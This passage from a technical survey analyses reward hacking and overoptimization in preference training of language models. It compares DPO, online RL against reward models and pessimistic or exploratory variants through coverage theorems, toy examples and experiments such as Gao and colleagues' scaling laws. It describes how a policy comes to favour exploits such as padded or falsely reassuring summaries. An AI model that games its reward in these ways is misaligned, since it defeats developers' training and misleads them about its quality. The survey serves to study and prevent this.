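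That defence is reasonable, but the theorem then compares a method that has a safeguard with one that doesn't. Song and colleagues show that discarding every policy with a KL divergence above 2R'/β before running DPO gives it the same guarantee as the online method. This is difficult in practice because the KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so estimating it requires sampling from that policy. Their hybrid method, HyPO, builds on this idea by adding a KL penalty on fresh unlabelled samples to the DPO loss, and it outperformed DPO in their tests.

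The KL divergence is infinite only because the reference policy gives y3 a probability of exactly zero. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case by definition, assigning the worst possible objective value to any DPO policy that puts probability where π_ref has none. But the problem remains when π_ref(y3) is merely tiny. If π_ref(y3) is 10⁻⁸, the policy that gives y3 9.5% has a KL divergence of about 1.56, compared with 0.13 for the optimal policy. The implicit reward of y3 is about 16, even though nobody has judged that response. This adds less than three millionths to the mean squared error, because π_ref almost never produces y3. Global coverage now holds with a constant of at least 10⁸, so Theorem 4.1 allows a loss on the order of ten million, although the two compared rewards differ by only about 1.

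Coverage in the KL ball can fail in the same way. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio π/π_ref for a response can be as large as exp(ε_kl / π(y|x)). For a response that the trained policy gives 10% of the time, that maximum is about 22,000 with a KL budget of 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ with a budget of 5. In the example above, the ratio was 9.5 million with a KL divergence of only 1.56. Theorem 4.2 is useful only if C_kl is reasonably small, and the KL budget alone doesn't ensure that.

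Huang and colleagues conclude from this exponential growth that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, online or offline. They count PPO against a fixed reward model as offline alignment, because the preference data are complete before the run starts. They cite a result for policies with a simple linear form, in which both PPO and DPO need more data when the worst-covered candidate policy is covered less well. They would like the sample size to depend only on coverage of the policy one hopes to match. They measure coverage by the average of π/π_ref over a policy's own responses, where a lower value means better coverage. In the example, this average is 1.25 for the optimal policy and about 900,000 for the policy that gives y3 a probability of 9.5%, so the data cover the optimal policy well. They therefore argue that overoptimization is partly due to the algorithms, which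 don't make the best use of the data.

Song and colleagues agree that the KL penalty is weak. They conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone isn't enough for standard online training, and that explicit pessimism is needed to succeed with only that coverage.

Online training also gets no new information about preferences from its samples if the reward model is fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a lower bound for every method that learns only from n comparisons between responses sampled from the starting policy. In the worst case, the error in the learned policy's parameters is at least on the order of √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target. They present this as a limit on offline learning, but it also applies to PPO against a reward model fitted to those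 n comparisons, because the responses PPO samples add no preference data. The advantage in Theorem 4.2 comes from the bounded score and the KL penalty, and neither adds information about unseen responses.

### Which minimizer training picks

Proposition 4.1 shows that at least one policy that fits the data is bad, but not that training would produce such a policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output the implicit reward in the counterexample. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is statistical and leaves out optimization.

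Gradient descent finds a harmless minimizer in the simplest case, where the policy has one independently adjustable logit per response. There, log π(y1) − log π(y2) is the difference between two logits, so a gradient step on a comparison raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and doesn't change y3's. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 10⁻⁸), the logits of y1 and y2 move apart by log 3 in total, until y1 is three times as likely as y2. The probability of y3 falls slightly, to about 0.87 × 10⁻⁸. The policy with 9.5% on y3 has the same loss, but gradient descent doesn't reach it from this starting point. With the two contradictory labels, gradient descent wouldn't leave (0.5, 0.5, 0), since the gradient there is zero on average.

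The unseen response, y3, can become slightly more likely if people prefer the response that π_ref gives less often. For example, if y1 starts out e² times as likely as y2 and training makes them equally likely, the probability of y3 grows by a factor of about 1.5, which is far smaller than a rise from 10⁻⁸ to 9.5%.

Song and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a less reassuring result. They used 500 independent responses with random rewards between −10 and 10 and trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among the first 250. The average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose during training. Plain gradient descent on independent logits can't cause this rise from a uniform start, because the sum of the compared logits stays fixed and spreading them out only increases their total weight. The rise presumably reflects a different starting policy, parametrization or optimizer. Whatever the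 cause, DPO raised the probability of responses whose rewards it had no information about.

Unlike a table of independent logits, a language model shares parameters across responses, so an update on one comparison also changes the probabilities of responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Gopalan and colleagues cite work in which a single gradient step on the DPO loss lowers the probability of the preferred response, so some other response must become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small neural network on one comparison in a toy decision tree, and it moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Whether such shifts do harm depends on how the model generalizes.

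### When shared parameters fill the gap

Song and colleagues give an example in which shared parameters help. Three responses, y1, y2 and y3, have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the true reward is linear in the features. The rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10 if the weights printed in the paper are swapped. The printed weights would make y3 the worst response, but the swapped weights give the behaviour the paper describes. The data contain only comparisons between y1 and y2, and people prefer y2 99% of the time.

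The comparisons imply that y2's reward is 4.5 higher than y1's. Moving from y2 to y3 changes the features by the same amount in the same direction, so a linear reward must be another 4.5 higher for y3. DPO and a separate linear reward model both give this result. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives y3 a probability of 98.9%, while y2, the preferred response, falls from 33% to about 1%. In this case, lowering the probability of both compared responses is correct.

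Song and colleagues also checked this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features per response. The 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online method with a learned reward model raised the probability of the best response while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data.

In their analysis of DPO with linear policies, Kim and colleagues define coverage by comparing how widely the features vary under the two policies, rather than by the ratio π/π_ref over the data. The dataset contains no copy of y3, so coverage of responses fails completely, but y1 and y2 together cover both features. Kim and colleagues note that their coverage constant is never larger than the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller. Coverage for language models is therefore less hopeless than the figure of 10^164 suggests,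 provided that their features are the right ones.

The same calculation can also produce an exploit. Suppose the three responses are a short, a medium and a very long summary, and their features vary with length. If labelers prefer the medium summary to the short one, the linear model predicts that the very long one is better still. But the true reward may fall at that length because the extra words are padding. The learned policy would still give the padded summary 98.9% probability, whether it was trained with DPO or online against the linear reward model. Online training would sample the long summary, and the reward model would score it highly, while DPO would never sample it. Park and colleagues found something similar when DPO models wrote summaries twice as long as those in the data.

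Gopalan and colleagues show that shared parameters can cause harm even when every response is well covered. Their example has three responses, y1, y2 and y3, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform reference policy, so global coverage holds with C_glo = 3. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can't make y1 more likely without making y2 less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between y1 and y3, DPO fits the reward gap of 1 between them, which gives θ = 1 at β = 1. The resulting policy gives y1 67% and y3 24%, while y2, the best response, falls from 33% to 9%. The average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.85.

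If the data had mostly compared y1 with y2, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. Online training with an accurate reward model would also do so, since it evaluates the policy's average reward over all its responses. Gopalan and colleagues present the example as proof that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO. It doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, because the theorem assumes that the implicit reward is already accurate, and no value of θ makes it accurate here. But it shows that the theorem depends heavily on that assumption. For a language model, the number of comparisons of each kind can matter as much as which responses appear in the data.

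### Coverage that improves during training

In Theorems 4.1 and 4.2, coverage is measured once, from the reference policy. When new responses are sampled from the policy and labeled during training, coverage changes. Suppose π_ref gives a good response a probability of 10⁻⁴. A batch of 100,000 pairs contains about 20 copies of it, enough for a rough estimate of its quality. If an update on that batch raises its probability to 10%, the next 100,000 pairs contain about 20,000 copies.

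Kim and colleagues call this coverage improvement and prove that it can make training much faster. They analyze a simple version of DPO that repeatedly samples a batch from the current policy, labels it and updates, with policies that are linear in their features. If each batch exceeds a threshold set by the coverage constant C, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, and reaching an error of ε takes about C · log(1/ε) comparisons in total. Offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, that is 4.6 C against 10,000 C, ignoring constant factors. This advantage doesn't extend to arbitrarily small errors, because label noise limits every method to an error of roughly 1/√n with n comparisons. The first batch must also be of order C to include enough samples to find the good responses.

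The speed-up also assumes that labels follow the true reward on every new batch. This assumption fits iterative training with careful human raters better than online training against a frozen reward model. If a frozen model provides the labels, the same mathematics applies, but the target becomes the optimal policy for that model's scores. Fresh samples also improve coverage of responses the model overrates, so they would speed up the approach to an exploit as readily as to a good response.

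### What the guarantees permit

Song and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 limits how much worse the online policy can be than the best policy, in terms of the reward model's average error and the coverage constant. It doesn't limit how often the policy gives a response that the reward model overrates, so it is too narrow to support their suggestion that the separation explains why online methods are less prone to reward hacking in practice.

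The exploit from the previous section, which has a starting probability of 10⁻⁸, is consistent with the guarantee. If β = 1 and the reward model scores every ordinary response at −10 and the exploit at +10, although the exploit's true reward is also −10, the optimal policy for these scores gives the exploit 83% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is about 14.8, below the limit of 2R'/β = 20 in Lemma 4.1. The reward model's mean squared error over responses from π_ref is 10⁻⁸ · 20², or four millionths, so it would look almost perfect on held-out data. The ratio π/π_ref for the exploit is about 83 million, and multiplying it by the square root of the error, 0.002, gives a permitted loss on the order of 166,000. The actual loss in J is 14.8, so the theorem holds even though the policy gives the exploit most of the time.

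Theorem 4.2 also describes the policy that exactly maximizes the penalized score, which already uses every exploit whose extra score outweighs the added KL penalty. A real run that samples a million responses has only about a 1% chance of producing this exploit, unless rewards for related responses first make it more likely. Limited sampling therefore gives some protection that the theorem leaves out. A larger β and a tighter limit on the scores also help. With β fixed at 1, clipping the scores to between −5 and 5 would cut the exploit's advantage to 10 and its share of the policy's responses to about 0.02%.

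The theorems for offline training bound extrapolation error only when the data has good coverage. The 9.5% on y3 is an example of this error. The response y3 could be excellent or useless, and DPO has no penalty on the policy's own samples to correct the policy when it drifts.

None of these results cover inherited exploits, because Song, Huang, Kim and their colleagues assume that the labels come from the true reward, with only the random noise of the Bradley-Terry model. If the raters are biased, better coverage lets either method learn their bias more accurately.

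## Theory: small samples, caution and deliberate exploration

The theorems of Song and colleagues assume a learned reward with a known average error and show how much harm poor coverage can do. In a finite dataset, poor coverage also causes error in the learned reward. If a dataset compares a response only once, the only direct evidence about it is one person's choice, and people don't always choose the better response. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) examine how an unlucky choice affects a policy trained offline.

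### When one comparison goes the wrong way

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response one reward unit worse than its rival still wins about 27% of comparisons. If a dataset contains 1,000 poor responses and compares each of them once with a response one unit better, raters will prefer about 270 of the poor ones. Repeating the comparisons corrects this slowly. The chance that the poor response wins most of its comparisons is 18% with three comparisons, 6.5% with nine and under 1% with 25. Datasets of free text seldom compare the same response that often.

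Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that the data rarely cover looks good by chance, and the policy learns to favour it. In Type II, a good response with little coverage looks bad by chance, and the policy learns to avoid it. A Type I response is an inherited exploit because a label in the data favours it, but it comes from noise rather than the raters' preferences. More labels therefore remove it, which they would not do for a bias that raters share. Type II creates no exploit but makes an initially good policy worse.

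Proposition 1 shows that Type I can defeat several methods at any sample size N of at least 2. There are three possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^θ, with a separate θ between 0 and 1 for each. Response 1 has reward 1 and response 3 has reward 0. Each of the N comparisons sets response 1 against response 2 with probability 1 − 1/N, and against response 3 with probability 1/N. The failure needs two events:

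- Response 3 appears in exactly one comparison. The probability is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is at least 1/e.
- Response 3 wins that comparison, which has probability 1/(1 + e), the 27% above.

Both happen with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 0.099. When they do, DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by response length) all end more than 0.15 below the best available policy.

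The proof even assumes the learner knows the correct θ for responses 1 and 2, so it only has to learn response 3's θ. Response 3 wins its only comparison, so DPO's loss keeps falling as this θ rises, and training pushes it to the cap of 1. This happens for any value of β, because β rescales the loss but the loss still falls as θ rises.

The proposition covers two versions of the problem. In the first, response 2 is worthless and the starting policy is uniform. DPO raises the average reward from 0.333 to 0.422, but the best policy would reach 0.576. In the second, response 2 is as good as response 1 and the starting policy is already the best one, with an average reward of 0.845. DPO makes this policy uniform, which lowers the average reward to 0.667.

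The proof for IPO uses only the version in which the policy improves. In the other version, IPO's squared loss is minimized at a fixed lead of 1/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of regularization. At τ = 5, the same unlucky comparison would lower the average reward only from 0.845 to 0.831.

In Proposition 2, the starting policy is instead the best available and gives the one good response 58% of the time. With the same minimum probability as before, that response appears in one comparison and loses it, and DPO then cuts its share to a third. IPO also fails if τ is at most 1, as does DPO with an added supervised term that rewards imitating the preferred responses.

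Rashidinejad and Tian consider their result on Type I stronger than earlier proofs that DPO can fail. The proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues relies on unbounded rewards. The counterexample by Huang and colleagues requires a response's parameters to change even though no comparison includes that response, and gradient descent wouldn't change them. The argument by Song and colleagues relies on events whose probability approaches zero. The objection about gradient descent is fair and consistent with the calculation for independent logits in the previous section.

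But the proof covers "any sample size" by building a new problem for each N, in which response 3 becomes rarer as the dataset grows and appears about once on average. If response 3 kept a fixed 1% share of comparisons, a dataset of 10,000 would contain about 100 comparisons involving it, and it would almost never win the majority. So the proposition describes the rare responses that remain in any dataset of free text, however large, rather than a permanent failure of DPO. It also leaves out shared parameters, which let a language model pool the evidence from many similar responses.

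### Pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning has a standard remedy for Type I errors, called pessimism. It judges each policy by the lowest reward that the data still allow. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for preference data, FREEHAND, which has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
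2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the best fit.
3. For each policy, find the function in this set that gives it the lowest average reward, relative to the average reward of a reference distribution. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The subtraction in step 3 is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Suppose response 3 has won its single comparison with response 1. The best fit makes response 3 better by one unit, so the log-likelihood of the label is log σ(1) = −0.31. The true reward function makes response 3 worse by one unit, which gives log σ(−1) = −1.31. This is 1 below the best fit, so a slack of 3 keeps the true function in the set. Step 3 then evaluates response 3 with that unfavourable function, and the policy avoids the response. If response 3 had won 20 comparisons out of 20, the true function's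 log-likelihood would be 20 below the best fit's. Every function that ranks response 3 below response 1 would drop out of the set, and the policy could safely use response 3.

Theorem 1 bounds the learned policy's shortfall relative to any target policy in proportion to C/√N, where C is smaller when the data cover that target better. Coverage of other policies doesn't affect the bound, so the learned policy competes with the best policy that the data cover well, even if the dataset also contains scattered comparisons of poor responses. If the target is the reference distribution itself, C is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the data. DPO has no such guarantee, as its fall from 0.845 to 0.667 shows.

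Pessimism can't protect a good response with little coverage, because it penalizes that response too. Rashidinejad and Tian note that the usual guarantees, which don't assume that training starts from a good model, don't cover Type II. Pessimism also can't correct for biased raters. If raters consistently prefer padding, every reward function that fits their labels rewards padding, including the worst-case one.

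Data that cover every individual token well are also not enough when people compare only whole responses. Zhan and colleagues prove that any method can still have a large error on such data, however many comparisons there are, because modest ratios for single tokens multiply into a huge ratio for the whole response, as they did for the 35-token summaries. The coefficient C can be far smaller if the reward has a simple structure, such as being linear in a few features.

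### Cautious methods for language models

Step 3 of FREEHAND is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be run as written on a language model. They suggest a relaxed version that replaces the set of reward functions with a penalty term.

Huang and colleagues obtain pessimism from a one-line change to DPO. DPO's implicit reward is β · log z, where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Their method, χPO, replaces it with β · (z + log z) and clips the difference in this reward between the two responses in a pair. This amounts to adding a second penalty, the χ² divergence, which is in effect the average of z over the trained policy's own responses. The previous section used this average to measure coverage, so the penalty is largest for the policies about which the comparisons provide the least information.

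Using both penalties restrains the exploit much more than the KL penalty alone. If the exploit has a starting probability of 10⁻⁸ and a reward advantage of 20β, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone gives it 83% of the time. With both penalties, the ratio z of its final probability to its starting probability solves z + log z = 21, so z is about 18 and the probability rises only to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. To reach a share of 50%, the exploit would need an advantage of about 50 million β, compared with 18.4β under the KL penalty. However, the two penalties would hold back an excellent response that the reference policy rarely gives just as firmly. The same penalty also works in an online run against a separate reward model.

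Theorem 3.1 bounds χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy by the sum of three terms. If C is that policy's coverage and n is the number of preference comparisons, the terms are an estimation error of order √(C/n), a loss from the penalty of β · C, and an overfitting error of order 1/(βn). Unlike the guarantees for DPO, this bound doesn't depend on the coverage of other policies, so the relevant C in the previous section's example is the optimal policy's, 1.25.

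Two details make the bound less useful in practice. The ideal β depends on C, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose β from the data. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 7 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 5. It arises because, under the Bradley-Terry model, once a response almost always wins, further wins reveal little about how much higher its reward is.

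The guarantee also assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Proposition 1 includes a case where χPO fails for β up to 1/3, but Rashidinejad and Tian explain that this doesn't contradict the theorem because the data in their example don't come from the reference policy. That policy gives the poor response 15.5% of the time. If it had produced the pairs, about 29% of them would contain that response, so one unlucky label would hardly matter. Developers often train on comparisons between other models' responses, but the guarantee doesn't cover such data.

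Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments fit this explanation. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and scored them on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. With pairs sampled from the initial model, χPO's length-corrected win rates were 42.1% and 44.3% on two sets of prompts, against 40.9% and 44.2% for DPO. With existing pairs from other sources, χPO's win rates were 11.1% and 13.2%, against 18.5% and 22.5% for DPO. The runs on existing pairs also started from much weaker models, so the differences between the two settings can't be attributed to the source of the pairs alone.

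The theorem also assumes that the implicit reward has a bounded range over all responses, including unseen ones. Suppose again that people prefer y1 to y2 75% of the time, that no comparison involves y3, and that β = 1. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between y1 and y2, apart from 10⁻⁸ on y3. The policy (0.636, 0.364, 0) minimizes the χPO loss and is the intended answer. The policy (0.5, 0.266, 0.234) also minimizes it, because the difference between the implicit rewards of y1 and y2 is the same. The assumption excludes the second policy, since its implicit reward for y3 is about 23 million. The clipping in the loss doesn't exclude it, because clipping acts only on compared pairs. In practice, χPO relies on gradient descent to avoid reaching such policies, just as DPO does.

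Rashidinejad and Tian propose their own method, POWER. Like FREEHAND, it optimizes the policy against an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data, but it adds an entropy bonus that reduces the problem to a single loss. The practical loss combines a DPO-like term, which divides log-probabilities by response length, with a supervised term that raises the probability of preferred responses. In the Type I example, the supervised term favours the responses that won the other N − 1 comparisons, and a weight of about 4.7/N is enough to recover the best policy.

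POWER still fails in the Type II example, with a loss above 0.2. The full method, POWER-DL, therefore adds dynamic labels, which gradually move during training toward the value at which the gradient is zero. In a simple model with one parameter per response, dynamic labels keep preferences between rarely compared responses close to their initial values, while preferences between often compared responses converge to the observed win rate. There are separate proofs for POWER and for dynamic labels, but none for the combination.

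POWER-DL beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all four setups, by between 4.5 and 13.0 points. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, its score stayed within a point of the initial model's or rose by up to 7.1 points, while SimPO lost up to 13.7 points. These results are encouraging at a realistic scale, though AlpacaEval's judge only approximates what people want. The supervised term trains the model to imitate whatever the raters preferred, so POWER-DL offers little protection against exploits that come from the raters' own preferences. Length is a partial exception, because dividing by response length discourages long answers.

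### Optimism when new labels keep arriving

Pessimism makes sense when the dataset is fixed. If raters will label new responses, a learner can try an uncertain response, because the label will show whether it was good. An optimistic learner scores each response by the highest reward consistent with the data, which steers the policy toward responses about which little is known.

Adding or subtracting the same term in the loss can make a policy cautious or exploratory. In the example with y1, y2 and y3, every policy of the form (0.75s, 0.25s, 1 − s) minimizes the DPO loss. Adding a supervised term that rewards probability on responses from the reference policy selects an s close to 1, so the policy almost never produces y3. Subtracting that term selects a small s, so the policy often produces y3, and raters judge it in the next round.

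Exploratory preference optimization, by Xie and colleagues (2024), subtracts the term in this way. According to Huang and colleagues, it has guarantees for general classes of policies. They find this surprising because they also prove that the pessimistic version can fail unless the class is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class also belongs to it. Language models don't meet that condition.

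Iterative training helps even without deliberate exploration. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits Xiong and colleagues (2024) and Song and colleagues with showing that iterative DPO has weaker coverage requirements than DPO on a fixed dataset.

Posterior sampling is another way to explore. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, draws one at random, chooses the best response under it and updates the distribution on the resulting label. A response with an uncertain reward is best in some draws, so the learner tries it occasionally and stops once the labels favor other responses. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) starts such a sampler from offline comparisons and models each rater's competence. In a comparison with DPO and IPO, the best results required online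 learning when the reference policy was far from the optimal one.

### What exploration does to exploits

The effect on exploits depends on who supplies the new labels. Suppose that ending a summary by assuring the reader that nothing important is missing makes it one reward unit worse than an ordinary ending would, and that the learner initially considers one unit better and one unit worse equally likely. Each comparison between the two endings changes the log-odds by 1, in the right direction 73% of the time, so the average shift toward the right answer is 0.46. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against the ending requires three more losses than wins, which takes about 6.5 comparisons on average. An optimistic learner will therefore try the ending, produce a few poor summaries and give it up.

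Testing for one exploit this way takes few labels, but testing for all of them takes too many. At 6.5 labels each, 100,000 labels would cover about 15,000 possible exploits, so exploration also depends on shared features that let one label count for many responses. The labels must also reflect the true reward. If raters like the reassuring ending, new labels will confirm its high estimated reward, and exploration will find more responses that exploit the same weakness than the original data contained.

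A frozen reward model that overrates the ending overrates it every time, so more queries can't correct the mistake. Exploration only leads to the exploit sooner. For the exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁸, an exploration rule that raised this to one in 10,000 would cut the expected wait for the first copy from 100 million draws to 10,000. Optimism against a frozen scorer thus removes the protection that limited sampling provides, so pessimism, for example through the χ² penalty, suits this case better.

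Huang and colleagues attribute online methods' success against overoptimization to new feedback that repeatedly improves the reward model. Iterative training doesn't always include such feedback, because developers often label new responses with an existing reward model. Rashidinejad and Tian, for example, sampled five or ten responses per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. Further rounds of this kind would add new responses but no new information about what people want, as in training against a fixed reward model.

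### DPO compared with a separate reward model

A second line of theory compares DPO with two-stage training, in which developers fit a reward model and then optimize the policy online against it. The methods have the same solution if both models can represent the right answer and data are unlimited. Shi and colleagues keep the unlimited data but let the models be too weak:

- If only the policy is too weak, two-stage training still finds the best policy that the model can represent. DPO can end with a worse one, and sampling new pairs from the current policy doesn't close the gap.
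- If only the reward model is too weak, DPO reaches the optimal policy and two-stage training can fall short.
- If both are too weak to the same degree, two-stage training and offline DPO do equally well. Online DPO can beat both, because it gathers labels on the responses that the current policy gives.

Online DPO's advantage in the last case assumes labels that follow people's true preferences, so it doesn't carry over to labels from a frozen reward model.

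A policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too weak, because it has a harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must account, at every token, for how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. Suppose a response has two tokens, the reward is 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise, and β = 1. The reference policy gets the second token right 90% of the time after first token A and 10% of the time after first token B. The reward ignores the first token, but the optimal policy has to value A at log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 and B at log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16. Both values depend on how often the reference policy gets the second token right.

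With limited data, this extra burden can make DPO less efficient. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most on the order of √(k · log d / n), while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 5,000, the bounds are 0.12 and 0.20, ignoring constant factors. Beyond about d²/(k · log d) comparisons (roughly 14,500 here), they no longer show that the reward model is better. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward modelling did better than DPO as the data became scarcer. Shi and colleagues also report an analysis by Nika and colleagues (2024) in which DPO's error grows as β shrinks.

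These errors are averages over pairs in the dataset, so they barely register an exploit that the reference policy almost never produces.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies how the choice of loss affects offline methods. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the optimal policy, provided that every policy's log-probabilities are bounded, and it improves with the curvature of the loss. DPO's logistic loss is nearly flat once the preferred response has a large lead in implicit reward. The loss is 0.0067 at a lead of 5 and 0.00005 at a lead of 10, so the data barely constrain large leads. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere and outperformed the logistic loss in the paper's summarization experiment.

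Agarwal and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of a KL divergence averaged over the optimal policy's responses, which mainly penalizes the learned policy for making good responses too unlikely. The policy from the previous section that gives an unseen response 9.5% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.1 from the optimum. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out extrapolation error.

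### Predictions for the four ways of training

The table applies the theory so far to standard methods that use neither pessimism nor optimism. The last row is the least certain because these theorems concern preference data. Its entries follow from the three conditions for reaching an exploit, with tests in place of a reward model.

| Way of training | Inherited exploits | Extrapolation error | Discovered exploits | What limits the damage |
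|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Yes, from the raters' taste and from lucky labels on rare responses | Yes, where coverage is poor, and no later score corrects it | No, because the policy samples nothing | Good coverage, a loss that stops pushing, short training, pessimism |
| Iterative, with new human labels | Yes, from the raters' taste; lucky labels lose influence as comparisons accumulate | Possible within a round; the next round corrects it if the policy samples the response | Only those that raters also reward; with a fixed labelling model, the same ones as in online training | Accurate labels and frequent rounds |
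| Online, with a fixed reward model | Yes, through the reward model | Small in the policy, which pays a KL penalty on its own samples; the reward model's errors on unseen responses remain | Yes, if the policy samples them and their scores stand out | A larger KL weight, bounded scores, limited sampling, a χ² penalty |
| Live environment | Yes, from the starting policy and the examples that shaped it | Small, because the environment scores what the policy does | Yes, wherever the tests have a loophole that the policy samples | Better tests, and loopholes that the policy rarely stumbles on |

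## Experiments: exploits found by optimizing against a reward model

To see overoptimization, an experimenter has to measure the true reward at many points in a run. This is expensive with human raters, because neighbouring points differ so little that each needs many judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with a fixed model, and many later experiments have copied this design.

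### A large model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. They call it the gold reward model, and its score counts as the true reward by definition. The experiment has four steps:

1. A fine-tuned policy writes pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
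2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs and always prefers the response it scores higher.
3. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learn from 90,000 of these labels. They have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. An optimization method raises one proxy's score, while the gold model scores the same responses without influencing the run.

The optimization method is either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which shifts its outputs toward high scores without any training. The KL divergence of its output distribution from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

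### The two curves

Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to zero and measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score kept rising with d, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises and b how soon it starts to fall. The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2b · d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b · e^(a/b − 1). One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score for best-of-n sampling, but this is the distance at which the maximum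 occurs.

The table shows the formulas' results for a = 1 and a few values of b. These values are illustrative and not fitted to any run.

| Method | b | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 | 2,981 |

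Halving b doubles the best score that best-of-n sampling can reach. In reinforcement learning, it moves the peak score from a KL divergence of 7 to 403, because the formula for the peak's location has b in an exponent.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small d. They kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They also derived a version for repeated rounds of data collection.

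Noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of every gain in proxy score is then noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A fall requires a more unusual kind of noise, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to errors of the second kind, such as rewarding extra length beyond the point where it helps.

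### Bigger reward models, more comparisons

Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods. The fitted a for reinforcement learning hardly depended on the proxy's size, so larger proxies peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak score for a given size.

The policy's size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The experiment compared only two sizes and used models from 2022, so it is weak evidence about whether more capable policies exploit reward models more.

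In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, but it agrees with Huang and colleagues' argument that the penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data helped, but a and b showed no clear trend.

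Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for data. They treat the responses' true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the gain over the starting policy:

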